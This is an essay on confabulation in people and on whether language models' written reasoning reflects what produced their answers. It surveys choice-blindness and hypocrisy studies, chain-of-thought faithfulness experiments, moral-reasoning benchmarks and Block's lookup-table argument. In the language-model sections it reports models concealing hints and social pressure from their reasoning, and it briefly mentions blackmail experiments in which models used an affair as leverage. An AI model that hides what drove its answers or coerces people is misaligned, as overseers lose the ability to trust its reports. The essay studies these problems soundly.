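Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden found a way to make people explain a choice they had not made. As *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes, they showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People failed to notice 87 per cent of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

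In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) did the same with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard, with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news. One statement was that large-scale government surveillance of email should be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

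Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a new version underneath, in which such surveillance ought to be *permitted*. Their ratings stayed the same, so they now appeared to hold the opposite view. The experimenters asked them to read out and explain some of their answers, including two that had been reversed.

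People caught a little under half of the reversals, and usually thought they had misread the question. But 69 per cent of them missed at least one of their two. Three raters who had not seen the original answers judged which side people were arguing for. Based on the raters' unanimous judgements, 53 per cent of participants argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. Indifference to the issues doesn't explain all the misses, because even when people had given a rating of 1 or 9, they missed the reversal about a third of the time. People who said they held strong moral views were no better at noticing.

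This evidence is harder to dismiss than the stockings study because it applies to individuals. Someone who marks "forbid it" and a few minutes later argues that surveillance keeps people safe cannot be reporting what led her to mark the page. An interviewer who did not know the clipboard had been prepared would have heard someone giving sensible reasons for her opinion.

It is less clear whether she invented her reasons to explain a mark on a page or reconsidered the question and found some merit in surveillance. Hall and colleagues take the second possibility seriously. They suggest that people may be more open to changing their minds than surveys show, and that some of the reversed opinions might have lasted without the debriefing at the end. They also think their results pose a problem for Haidt's view. If moral opinions rest on gut feelings, a reversed statement should have felt wrong,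 and for many people it evidently did not.

### When something is at stake

In the experiments so far, people talked about acts or made choices that required no sacrifice. C. Daniel Batson wanted to know what people who talk about fairness do when being fair means giving something up. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) describes three small studies with 80 female undergraduates. Each had to assign one task to herself and another to a second participant. One task offered a chance of a reward, and the other was dull. In the first study nobody mentioned morality, and 16 of 20 women took the better task. Only one of them said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

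When the experimenters gave participants a coin they could choose to flip, ten of a group of 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten took the better task. If all ten had obeyed a fair coin, the chance of nine or more winning the better task would have been only about one in a hundred, so some of the women almost certainly ignored the result or reinterpreted it. As with "Tide", the arithmetic does not identify them. About five of the ten would have won honestly, and an observer outside the door would have heard all ten say that they had flipped a coin.

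A follow-up, *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), tested whether people had misread the coin in their own favour, perhaps by deciding only after it landed that tails meant the better task for them. Labelling the two sides of the coin did not make the results fair. Making participants more self-aware did, but only if moral standards had been mentioned beforehand. Otherwise, self-awareness had the opposite effect, and participants adjusted their standards to fit what they had done.

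In *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen report that people rated themselves as more moral when they had flipped the coin and taken the better task. They found no support for the idea that people who had honestly won the flip accounted for these higher ratings. In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) concludes from his experiments that people often want to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. He reports little evidence of a motive to be moral for its own sake.

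That conclusion goes beyond what the coin results show. Someone who flips the coin may sincerely hope to win fairly and look for excuses only after losing, which would be closer to weakness of will followed by rationalisation. Someone else may never have meant to obey it. A later paper, also called *Moral hypocrisy*, supports the less charitable view. In its three studies, 256 people divided money with someone else, and they were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide only when they could fudge the outcome. The researchers take this to mean that such hypocrites do not deceive themselves. On either account, people made the same statement, "I flipped a coin", and researchers could tell that something was wrong with it only because a real reward was at stake and the coin's odds were known.

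Oriel FeldmanHall and her colleagues in Cambridge compared real and imagined choices between gaining money and protecting another person's welfare. MRC CBU's *What we say and what we do* (2012), a summary from their research unit, reports that people were significantly more likely to harm someone for money when the choice was real. In the second study in the journal article, *What we say and what we do*, people's answers moved closer to what people did in the real situation as the imagined one was described in more detail. At least part of the gap therefore came from the lack of detail in the question. Aharoni and colleagues gave GPT-4 and the undergraduates one-sentence cases, which contained very little detail.

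Real stakes do not always make people behave worse than they say they would. At Ghent University, Dries Bostyn and his colleagues (2018) put people in front of two cages, one with a single mouse and one with five. The five would receive an electric shock unless the participant pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked, but the participants didn't know that. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, a separate group of 83 people who only imagined the scene were twice as likely to say they would do nothing as those who faced the mice were to do nothing. People who favoured judging acts by their outcomes were more likely to say they would press the button, but this preference was not associated with what people did when the mice were there.

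These two studies compare what people predicted they would do with what they did, and a prediction can be wrong even if nobody misreported a reason. The studies matter here because moral conversation consists largely of such predictions. People were more willing to do harm for money than they had said, and also more willing to act to save the five mice, so a judge can't correct what people say about themselves with one standard adjustment.

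### What the speaking half did not see

The most striking confabulations come from people whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. After this operation, each half can receive information that the other does not. If a picture appears briefly to the left of where someone is looking, only the right half receives it, and in most people only the left half can produce speech.

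In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a young patient known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken. His left hand chose a shovel. When asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

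The half of P.S.'s brain that was speaking had not seen the picture of snow, but it had seen his hand choose a shovel and found a reason that fitted. P.S. did not sound puzzled, and someone listening to him would have had no cause to doubt his answer. Gazzaniga and LeDoux could tell it was wrong only because they knew which picture each half had seen and which half was talking.

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes how researchers have since extended this conclusion from split-brain patients to everyone else. P.S.'s case shows that a person can give a fluent, sincere and false explanation without noticing anything wrong. But he had lost a connection that other people have, so his case does not show how often people with intact brains do the same. Evidence for that has to come from experiments like those with the stockings and the clipboard, in which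 researchers set up situations to produce mistakes.

### A useful fiction

Cushman accepts nearly all of this and still defends rationalisation. He thinks psychologists have explained how people rationalise but not why evolution would have produced creatures that do it. This is most puzzling when people believe the reasons they invent. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made an unconscious choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People who thought they had chosen Greece then liked it more. They had learnt nothing new about Greece, so this looks like a mistake.

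Cushman points out that reasoning is only one influence on what people do. Instinct, habit and social norms also guide behaviour, often well, because natural selection or long experience has shaped them. But they do not work through beliefs and desires, so people cannot use the knowledge built into them for planning. A baby who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If she then explains her movement as though she had believed it, the explanation is false, but it gives her a true belief that she can use elsewhere. Cushman calls such an explanation a useful fiction.

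On this view, a person who rationalises is working out which beliefs would make sense of what she did. She is not trying and failing to discover hidden reasons, and there may have been none to discover. Cushman argues that the beliefs she arrives at will, on average, be worth having.

Even if rationalising helps on average, it may do harm in some cases. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) objects that it puts false information into the picture of the world that people need for planning, and exposes them to delusion. Cushman himself notes that rationalising would be harmful if actions came only from sound reasoning or from mistakes, since it would then spread the mistakes. A nurse who hesitates over a dose out of long habit, and then explains that the patient's breathing looked shallow, may start to watch patients' breathing and become a better nurse. If she gives a rude patient less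 pain relief than he needs and then decides that he was not really in much pain, she has learnt something false and may undertreat the next rude patient too.

Reasons given after the fact have another use, whether or not the instinct behind the act was wise. Once the first nurse has told her colleagues that shallow breathing is a reason to withhold a dose, they can check whether that is good medicine. They can also hold her to it and ask her to explain when she ignores it. The shopkeeper who tells everyone that cheating children is wrong has made it harder for himself to cheat one. If Cushman is right that people tend to adopt the reasons they give, a stated reason may be a better guide to what someone will do next than to why she did what she just did.

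## Stated reasons and actual causes in language models

The reasoning a language model writes out before it answers may not have produced the answer. The dieter outside the cake shop also found his reason before he ate the cake, but it wasn't why he ate it. A hospital therefore can't be sure of telling Robot B from Robot A by reading their reasoning.

### How a model writes its reasons

A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece is usually a word or part of a word. It calculates what is likely to come next given the text so far, adds one piece, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. It produces its written reasoning, or chain of thought, in the same way.

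*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models became much better at complex problems when researchers prompted them to reason in steps. If a model writes that a patient has had three doses since noon, it can use that line in its next step, much as a person uses notes. The written reasoning therefore often helps produce the answer.

A model's written reasoning need not be a complete or accurate account of how it reached its answer. The model performs a vast number of arithmetical operations to produce each word, and the text doesn't show them. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that developers do not train current models to report every internal step. The model also still has the question as input when it answers. A remark in the question can therefore influence the answer by changing the written reasoning, or influence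 it directly without leaving any sign in that reasoning.

### Two tests of faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reports what produced its answer. Most researchers test it through the model's behaviour. They either introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it, or change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

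Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it. Mr Hale is more likely to survive if he gets the bed, and Mrs Lund has two small children. A model recommends Mr Hale. An experimenter asks again, adding that the hospital's director thinks Mrs Lund should have the bed. This time the model recommends Mrs Lund, and its reasoning discusses only her children.

In the planted-cue test, the experimenter checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the director. His opinion was the only change to the question, so it presumably changed the answer. A model that writes only about the children has failed to report that influence.

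In the altered-reasoning test, the experimenter leaves the director's opinion in the question but deletes the passage about the children from the model's reasoning and makes the model answer at once. The passage mattered if the model goes back to Mr Hale, but the model did not need it if it still recommends Mrs Lund. The experimenter could also rewrite the passage to say that the children are grown up, and see whether the model still recommends their mother.

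The two tests can give different results. The model might never mention the director, yet switch back to Mr Hale when the passage about the children is removed. In that case, the director's opinion affected the answer by changing which considerations the model wrote down. The children did affect the answer, but a reader would not learn why they became decisive only after the director had spoken.

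*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced several ways of altering a model's reasoning, including adding mistakes and paraphrasing it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably from task to task. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting a model's reasoning changed its answer much more often if the model had first broken the question into smaller ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the influence of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A model may need no reasoning to condemn an armed robbery, in which case whatever it writes about the victim's rights has no effect on its verdict.

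A changed answer can also mislead the experimenter. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation, found that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change what the models did. The study therefore compared partial reasoning with neutral filler text, and found that the content of the reasoning still made a modest difference. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) guards against the problem differently, by designing each change so that one particular answer should follow and counting only switches to that answer.

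### Cues that models do not mention

The planted-cue test has the same logic as Nisbett and Wilson's study of "ocean–moon" and "Tide". Its great advantage is that an experimenter can ask a model the same question with and without the cue to find out which answers the cue changed.

Miles Turpin and colleagues applied the method to chains of thought in 2023. They gave models cues such as an expert's supposed opinion, or a pattern in where the right answers appeared in sample questions. The cues changed the models' answers, but their reasoning did not mention the cues, just as no shopper mentioned the position of the stockings.

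Turpin's models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models with such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer in these tests, Claude acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes reasoning models that claimed to see no hints in a question while demonstrably using one.

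Young repeated the experiment with 12 models released for anyone to run. He asked 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. He set the models to always give their most likely response, so that chance would have little effect. In 10,276 runs the model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7 per cent of those it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

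Young's main method of measuring acknowledgement was to ask another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His other method was to search for phrases such as "the professor believes" and put only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The table gives the percentage of influenced runs that each method counted as acknowledging the hint. It leaves out the sixth hint, which only changed the order of the options.

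| What the hint said | Claude's verdict | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags attached to the question listed this answer as correct | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone had got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

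The models were least open about social pressure and most open about breaking rules, according to Claude's verdicts. Young had expected them to be least open about the subtler hints. By the other method, however, the models were most open about the professor, the source of that social pressure. The most likely explanation is that they nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not give his opinion as their reason. A person who says "I know my boss disagrees, but that isn't why I changed my mind" likewise mentions the boss without giving the boss's opinion as the reason.

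DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in Chen's. Young suggests the scores differ because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a particular model. But they do show that a model can change its answer because of something its reasoning leaves out, and that this was still common in early 2026.

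People who use these models often see only the final answer. Using a rougher search for keywords, Young found signs of the hint in the models' reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6 per cent of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap further. Young thinks the models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but a final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A patient who read only the robot's reply would usually not learn about the hint.

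### Pressure on a moral judgement

These questions had correct answers, and most were about science and other academic subjects. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) covers moral judgements as well. Its researchers told models that an authority, or most people, favoured a certain answer, then examined the models' reasoning to find where the pressure had taken effect.

In 16 per cent of the moral cases analysed, the model reasoned to the correct conclusion and then gave the answer that the pressure favoured. Someone comparing the reasoning with the answer could see that they did not match. In 81.6 per cent, the pressure had affected the reasoning itself, which never reached the correct conclusion. The model that wrote about Mrs Lund's children would belong in this second group. Its reasoning supports its recommendation, so a reader would have no reason to be suspicious.

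The mismatch was more common with factual questions, making up 27.2 per cent of the cases with an authority and 42.4 per cent of those with a majority. One plausible reason is that moral questions usually have considerations on both sides. A model under pressure to say that the capital of Australia is Sydney has few good arguments for that answer, but on a moral question about a patient it can usually find an argument in the patient's favour.

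The researchers also tried a simple change to the prompt to make the models more independent. In moral cases, the models then followed pressure towards the wrong answer less often, down from 37.1 to 16.3 per cent of the time, but they also followed pressure towards the right answer less often, down from 36.8 to 17.2 per cent. They were no better at telling good advice from bad. A hospital that measured only resistance to bad advice would have recorded an improvement and missed that the models also followed good advice less often.

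### Whether an omission is a falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have been too quick to call reasoning unfaithful. Any explanation in ordinary language has to leave out most of what happened inside the model, so an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

They tested three small models on three sets of questions. By the planted-cue test, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning was unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning that failed the test with three dots. This changed more than a fifth of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it did not mention the hint. Further analysis showed that a hint could influence an answer partly through reasoning that never mentioned it, as the director's opinion did through the passage about the children.

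They also asked each question many times. They argue that more attempts should not bring out a hint the model is hiding, but should eventually bring out one it left out only for lack of room. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. When the hint was a tag or a visual mark, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three.

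The figure of 90 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model mentions the hint with probability *p* each time, its chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

which is already about 89 per cent when *p* is only 13 per cent. A model that leaves out the professor seven times in eight would do almost as well as Zaman and Srivastava's best one. Someone who asks for advice normally asks once.

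An omission is not the same as a false statement, and reasoning can influence an answer without mentioning everything else that did. But when we judge moral reasoning, it matters what the model leaves out. If a doctor explains a decision without mentioning that she had slept badly, her explanation is incomplete, but few people would object. If she leaves out that the director told her what to decide, most people would say she has misled them.

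Incomplete reasoning can still be very informative. Young cites an argument by Bowen Baker and colleagues that investigators can use a chain of thought to detect bad behaviour even if it does not exactly match the model's computation. Written reasoning showed why Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle's wife, and it helped the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. A written plan to deceive someone is strong evidence against a model, but reasoning that mentions only patient safety is much weaker evidence in its favour, because Robot B could write the same.

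This source of evidence may also be getting worse, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Marking the reasoning

Another approach is to assess the quality of a model's moral reasoning, regardless of its role in producing the answer. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise researchers for paying too much attention to the verdicts models reach and too little to how well models argue for them.

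*MoReBench* (2025) is the largest attempt to correct this. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, some about giving advice and others about acting alone. In one, a person wonders whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases and weighted each from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). Reasoning scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

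A language model marks the responses, mainly the written reasoning. When developers keep a model's full reasoning secret, it usually marks a system-generated summary instead, which is even further removed from the computation. Two people who marked the same responses agreed well with each other, and the language model's marks matched theirs fairly closely.

The researchers also checked that the criteria did not favour one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two groups of arguments scored about the same. This is a strength in a test of moral reasoning, since decent people disagree about many of these cases. But if a good argument for either choice earns the same mark, a model could make its choice for some other reason and then write the appropriate argument, and the score wouldn't reveal it. Robot B, for example, would earn marks for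 discussing the risk of an overdose.

Leading models scored only about 60 to 75 when their analyses of moral cases were marked against criteria written by philosophers, and the researchers concluded that models' moral reasoning was lacking. Zhu and Lazar (2026) dispute this in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* They had models write the marking criteria instead. In a sample of 100 cases, criteria by Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included, weighted by importance, although its analyses of the same cases scored only 70.9. The model could evidently identify many considerations that it had left out of its analyses. Zhu and Lazar add, fairly, that nobody had tested people on the original task, so a score of 60 might be no worse than a person's.

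They also blame the wording of the philosophers' criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, the philosophers were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but many of the criteria required one particular line of argument or several things at once. GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. The revisions changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

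Some of that rise surely comes from correcting an unfair test, but some may come from making the test too easy. After the changes, Gemma 3 4B, a small model that can run on a laptop, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. The criteria-writing task has a similar problem. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7 per cent of the philosophers' points and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6. Zhu and Lazar take such results to mean that even small models have enough moral knowledge. That may be true, but a test that can hardly distinguish the weakest models from the strongest can't show that the strongest models reason well.

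Listing considerations is also easier when someone has already described the dilemma. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally did better than non-experts on standard moral cases, but warned that such cases may exaggerate the models' ability because the models don't have to find out what is relevant. Stahl made much the same point about computers in 2004. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on their task and still fail in a messier situation, and that their results do not settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

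### Arguments and choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, asked whether models choose in line with the arguments they give. They put six well-known dilemmas to 13 models and collected more than 600 responses. In one dilemma, a man called Heinz can't afford the drug that might save his dying wife, and has to decide whether to steal it.

Other models sorted the responses into the six stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. People at the lowest stages think about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle about social expectations and rules, and those at the top about abstract principles. According to the study, about 50 per cent of people are typically at stage 4 and 20 per cent at stages 5 and 6. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 per cent of the models' responses. Even the smallest model's responses were mostly at these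 two stages, and asking a model to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

Kasat and colleagues suspect that the models learnt to talk like people with mature moral judgement without acquiring the judgement, which they call moral ventriloquism. Developers train models partly on ratings of their answers, and raters like answers that appeal to rights and dignity. The researchers acknowledge that Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble what this training rewards, so the high scores were to be expected whether or not any reasoning produced them.

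Their other evidence is that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, and they conclude that the models do not respond to the details of a problem. That conclusion is too strong, because the stages are very broad. An answer about a broken promise and an answer about an overcrowded lifeboat can both appeal to abstract principles and have nothing else in common.

The models' choices and arguments mostly matched, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, repeatedly argued from high principles for choices that the researchers placed at stage 3 or 4, a pattern they call moral decoupling. This finding is less convincing because Kohlberg designed his scheme to classify the reasons people gave for their choices, and someone at any stage might say that Heinz should steal the drug or that he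 should not. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how far the models' responses differ from people's. In one place the range is about 0.20 to 0.76, and in another every model is above 0.60.

Even a perfect match between the choice and the argument would not establish faithfulness, because a competent writer makes the parts of a text agree. A mismatch is more informative, because it shows that the argument as written did not determine the choice.

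The choices in this study were also only stated, like those of the people who imagined the cages of mice. Giving models something to do allows a better comparison between what they say and how they act. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* examines moral judgement and moral action in three OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, using harmless but taboo acts like those in Haidt's interviews. Anthropic's blackmail experiments are still the clearest example of a gap between judgement and action, since Grok 3 Beta called using the affair unethical and then used it.

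### The facsimile problem

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a paper in *Nature* about what all such tests leave uncertain. They distinguish moral competence from moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers for whatever reason. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their "facsimile problem" as the possibility that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without holding any stable commitments.

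Models can imitate moral reasoning very well because their training data probably includes the standard dilemmas and decades of commentary on them. When a model gives a sensible answer to the Heinz dilemma, it may have reasoned about the case, or it may have combined points that philosophers have already made. The same doubt would apply to a student who had read as much, though no student has read that much.

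Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that recent research had led people to speak of moral expertise in models before anyone had tests for it. He and his colleagues argue that competence is worth testing for because it is probably the best evidence that a model will continue to perform well. A model helping a hospital allocate organs, for example, will face combinations of facts that nobody has tested it on. It has some chance of handling these cases if it responds to the relevant considerations, but if it only repeats familiar answers, it may not have a suitable one.

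They therefore propose questions that are new to models and that models can't answer well by guessing what people want to hear. UAB Reporter mentions one involving artificial insemination and "a father becoming his own half-brother". A model that relied on resemblance might well treat this as incest and object for reasons that don't apply, as many people did with Julie and Mark.

They would also ask the same question in different words and formats. The paper cites research in which models gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a brief reply. If a person opposed euthanasia on a multiple-choice form but supported it in a short essay, we would wonder what she thought. The clipboard experiment had to deceive people to produce a similar result.

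Their most promising proposal is to vary the facts of a case, changing some that matter morally and others that do not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but less so if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent judge should therefore change the verdict if told about the party, but not if told the lie happened on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. In the hospital case, the model should respond to a change in Mr Hale's chances of survival but not to a change in the colour of his pyjamas.

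Some models already do badly when irrelevant details change. Zhu and Lazar cite Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Such a shift is better evidence against competence than a low mark for an essay, because the researchers know that the emotional context should not have mattered. The evidence also holds whether or not the model mentioned that context in its reasoning.

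The relevance of some facts is harder to settle in advance than the relevance of pyjamas. For example, people disagree about whether Mrs Lund's children should count when a hospital allocates a bed. Haas and colleagues note that moral norms vary between cultures, and suggest that it may take a global effort to develop tests suited to each. So experimenters who vary the facts need to start with changes that almost everyone would judge alike. Their results will then be most reliable for cases where people already agree and so need advice least.

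*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes another form of adversarial testing. Its method is to classify the argument a model gives and then ask the standard critical questions for that type of argument. If the model relied on an expert's opinion, for instance, one question is whether the expert was qualified on the subject. A facsimile is expected to fail when its individual steps are challenged.

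Critical questions will probably expose a poor facsimile of moral reasoning. But models have also been trained on many replies to such questions, and the witness in Turing's game could cite scansion to defend "a summer's day" whether or not it had influenced the choice. Changing the facts of the case is harder to prepare for, because the model can't make up for a wrong decision with a good explanation.

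## What behaviour can establish and what it leaves open

Changing the facts of a case is still a behavioural test. A hospital that tested Robot A and Robot B this way would learn what each does in the chosen cases and would have to infer the rest. There is a general argument against that inference.

1. Two agents can reach their decisions by different processes and still do the same thing in every case that anyone tests.
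2. Moral competence depends partly on the process, because the agent's reasons count.
3. One of the agents may therefore be competent and the other not, although both pass.
4. Passing therefore does not establish competence.

The first premise is hard to deny, because any test covers a limited number of cases. Harnad relied on the same point about rival theories when he argued that a candidate needs a body. A utilitarian might reject the second premise and say that only results matter, but she should still care about the process, since it determines what the agent will do in untested cases.

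The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. If "establish" means "guarantee", even years of honest dealing do not establish that a colleague is honest. The argument leaves open how much evidence passing the test provides, which depends on what else could have produced the same behaviour and how likely those alternatives were.

### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could pass a Turing test with almost no processing. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that a person could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party's replies are sensible. To give the replies a consistent character, they write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and prints its next line.

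The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of all its jokes. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are excellent, but we can't use them to judge how well he plays chess.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the agent produces it. He argues that some processes, such as looking up a reply, are too simple to count. But he does not require the process to resemble ours, and he would call it chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent because they thought by quite different methods.

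Requiring a body would not rule out a machine that only looks up stored responses. Block argues that an intelligent creature could have eyes that work like film cameras, passing on pictures made of a limited number of dots. The number of possible picture sequences in an hour is finite, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a suitable movement for each. A robot built this way would pass an hour of Harnad's Total Turing Test.

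*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to accept if the machine really does converse as well as Aunt Bertha. The size of the lookup table is a more serious difficulty.

### Why nobody could build it

Suppose a conversation has only ten turns, and the judge chooses each time from a list of 1,000 questions. The number of possible conversations is

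1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰

and the machine needs a reply for the end of every one. If each reply takes up 100 bits, and a cubic centimetre of storage holds a trillion bits, the table would fill a cube about 46 kilometres high. With twenty turns, the cube would be about fifty times as wide as Neptune's orbit. Real judges are not limited to 1,000 questions. Block's own rough estimate for an hour of conversation was 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences at each of 100 steps, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

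Block replied that this doesn't matter. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his machine had to be logically possible but not necessarily physically possible. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, concedes this but argues that it barely weakens the test. We rarely demand logical certainty before we believe something, and a judge who accepts a minute chance of error can rule the table out.

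Shieber's argument has two parts. The first generalises from the conversations a judge has tried to those she has not. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random at a partly red board land on red, the board is very probably more than half red. Similarly, if a judge picks conversations at random and the machine replies sensibly in at least three quarters of them, it could very probably do so in more than half of all possible conversations. Shieber shows that the chance of being misled is less than e^(−*k*/16) for *k* conversations, which is about 1 in 500 when *k* is 100. The calculation assumes that the judge picks each conversation independently and from the whole range of possibilities.

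The second part concerns storage. A machine that works by memory must already hold replies for all those untried conversations, and their number doubles with every extra bit of information in the judge's questions. Shieber generously allows the universe 10²⁰⁰ bits of storage. The longest conversation such a store could cover is then

log₂ 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 670 bits

English carries about one bit per character, so this comes to about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. The limit depends only weakly on the estimate of how much information the universe can hold. If it could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would still be only about 800 words.

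Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the limit on how long a memorizing machine could pass a Turing test to about 27 seconds, because a machine the size of the universe would take too long to fetch its answers. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre could pass for about six seconds.

Block had suggested that a smaller machine might pass with a limited table and some conversational tricks, since real people ramble and lose track of what they were saying. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test (2014)* rejects this reply because an argument about a table must assume an exhaustive table and can't rely on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That seems right, since Block's example works only if the machine is obviously stupid, and a machine with tricks good enough to fool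 a determined judge for an hour would not be.

Passing a long and varied test is therefore strong evidence that a machine has some general procedure for producing replies, but only for the judge who ran the test. Shieber points out that a transcript proves much less to anyone else, because the judge may have asked only questions the machine was prepared to answer. He calls this a "cooked demo". A hospital that buys a robot based on its maker's transcripts can't tell whether they come from cooked demos.

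### Robot B is small

None of this helps with Robot B, which uses a general procedure, though the wrong one, rather than a table. The procedure needs a price list, a rule about spending and enough pharmacology to compose an excuse, all of which would easily fit in an ordinary computer.

Shieber's reply succeeds because the only kind of unintelligent machine that threatened the test would be too big to exist. Block remarks that it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Someone who can work out what a clever person would say, whatever the question, is clever. Pretending to be kind is different. Working out what a kind nurse would say does not take kindness, so machines that only pretend to be moral can be small, cheap to build and common.

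Block also described machines that avoid the size objection because they don't need an enormous table. One simulates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in his body, and another does so by applying a complete theory of his psychology. Block thought it arguable that neither would be intelligent. According to Shieber, Block later said that his remarks about the second machine went too far.

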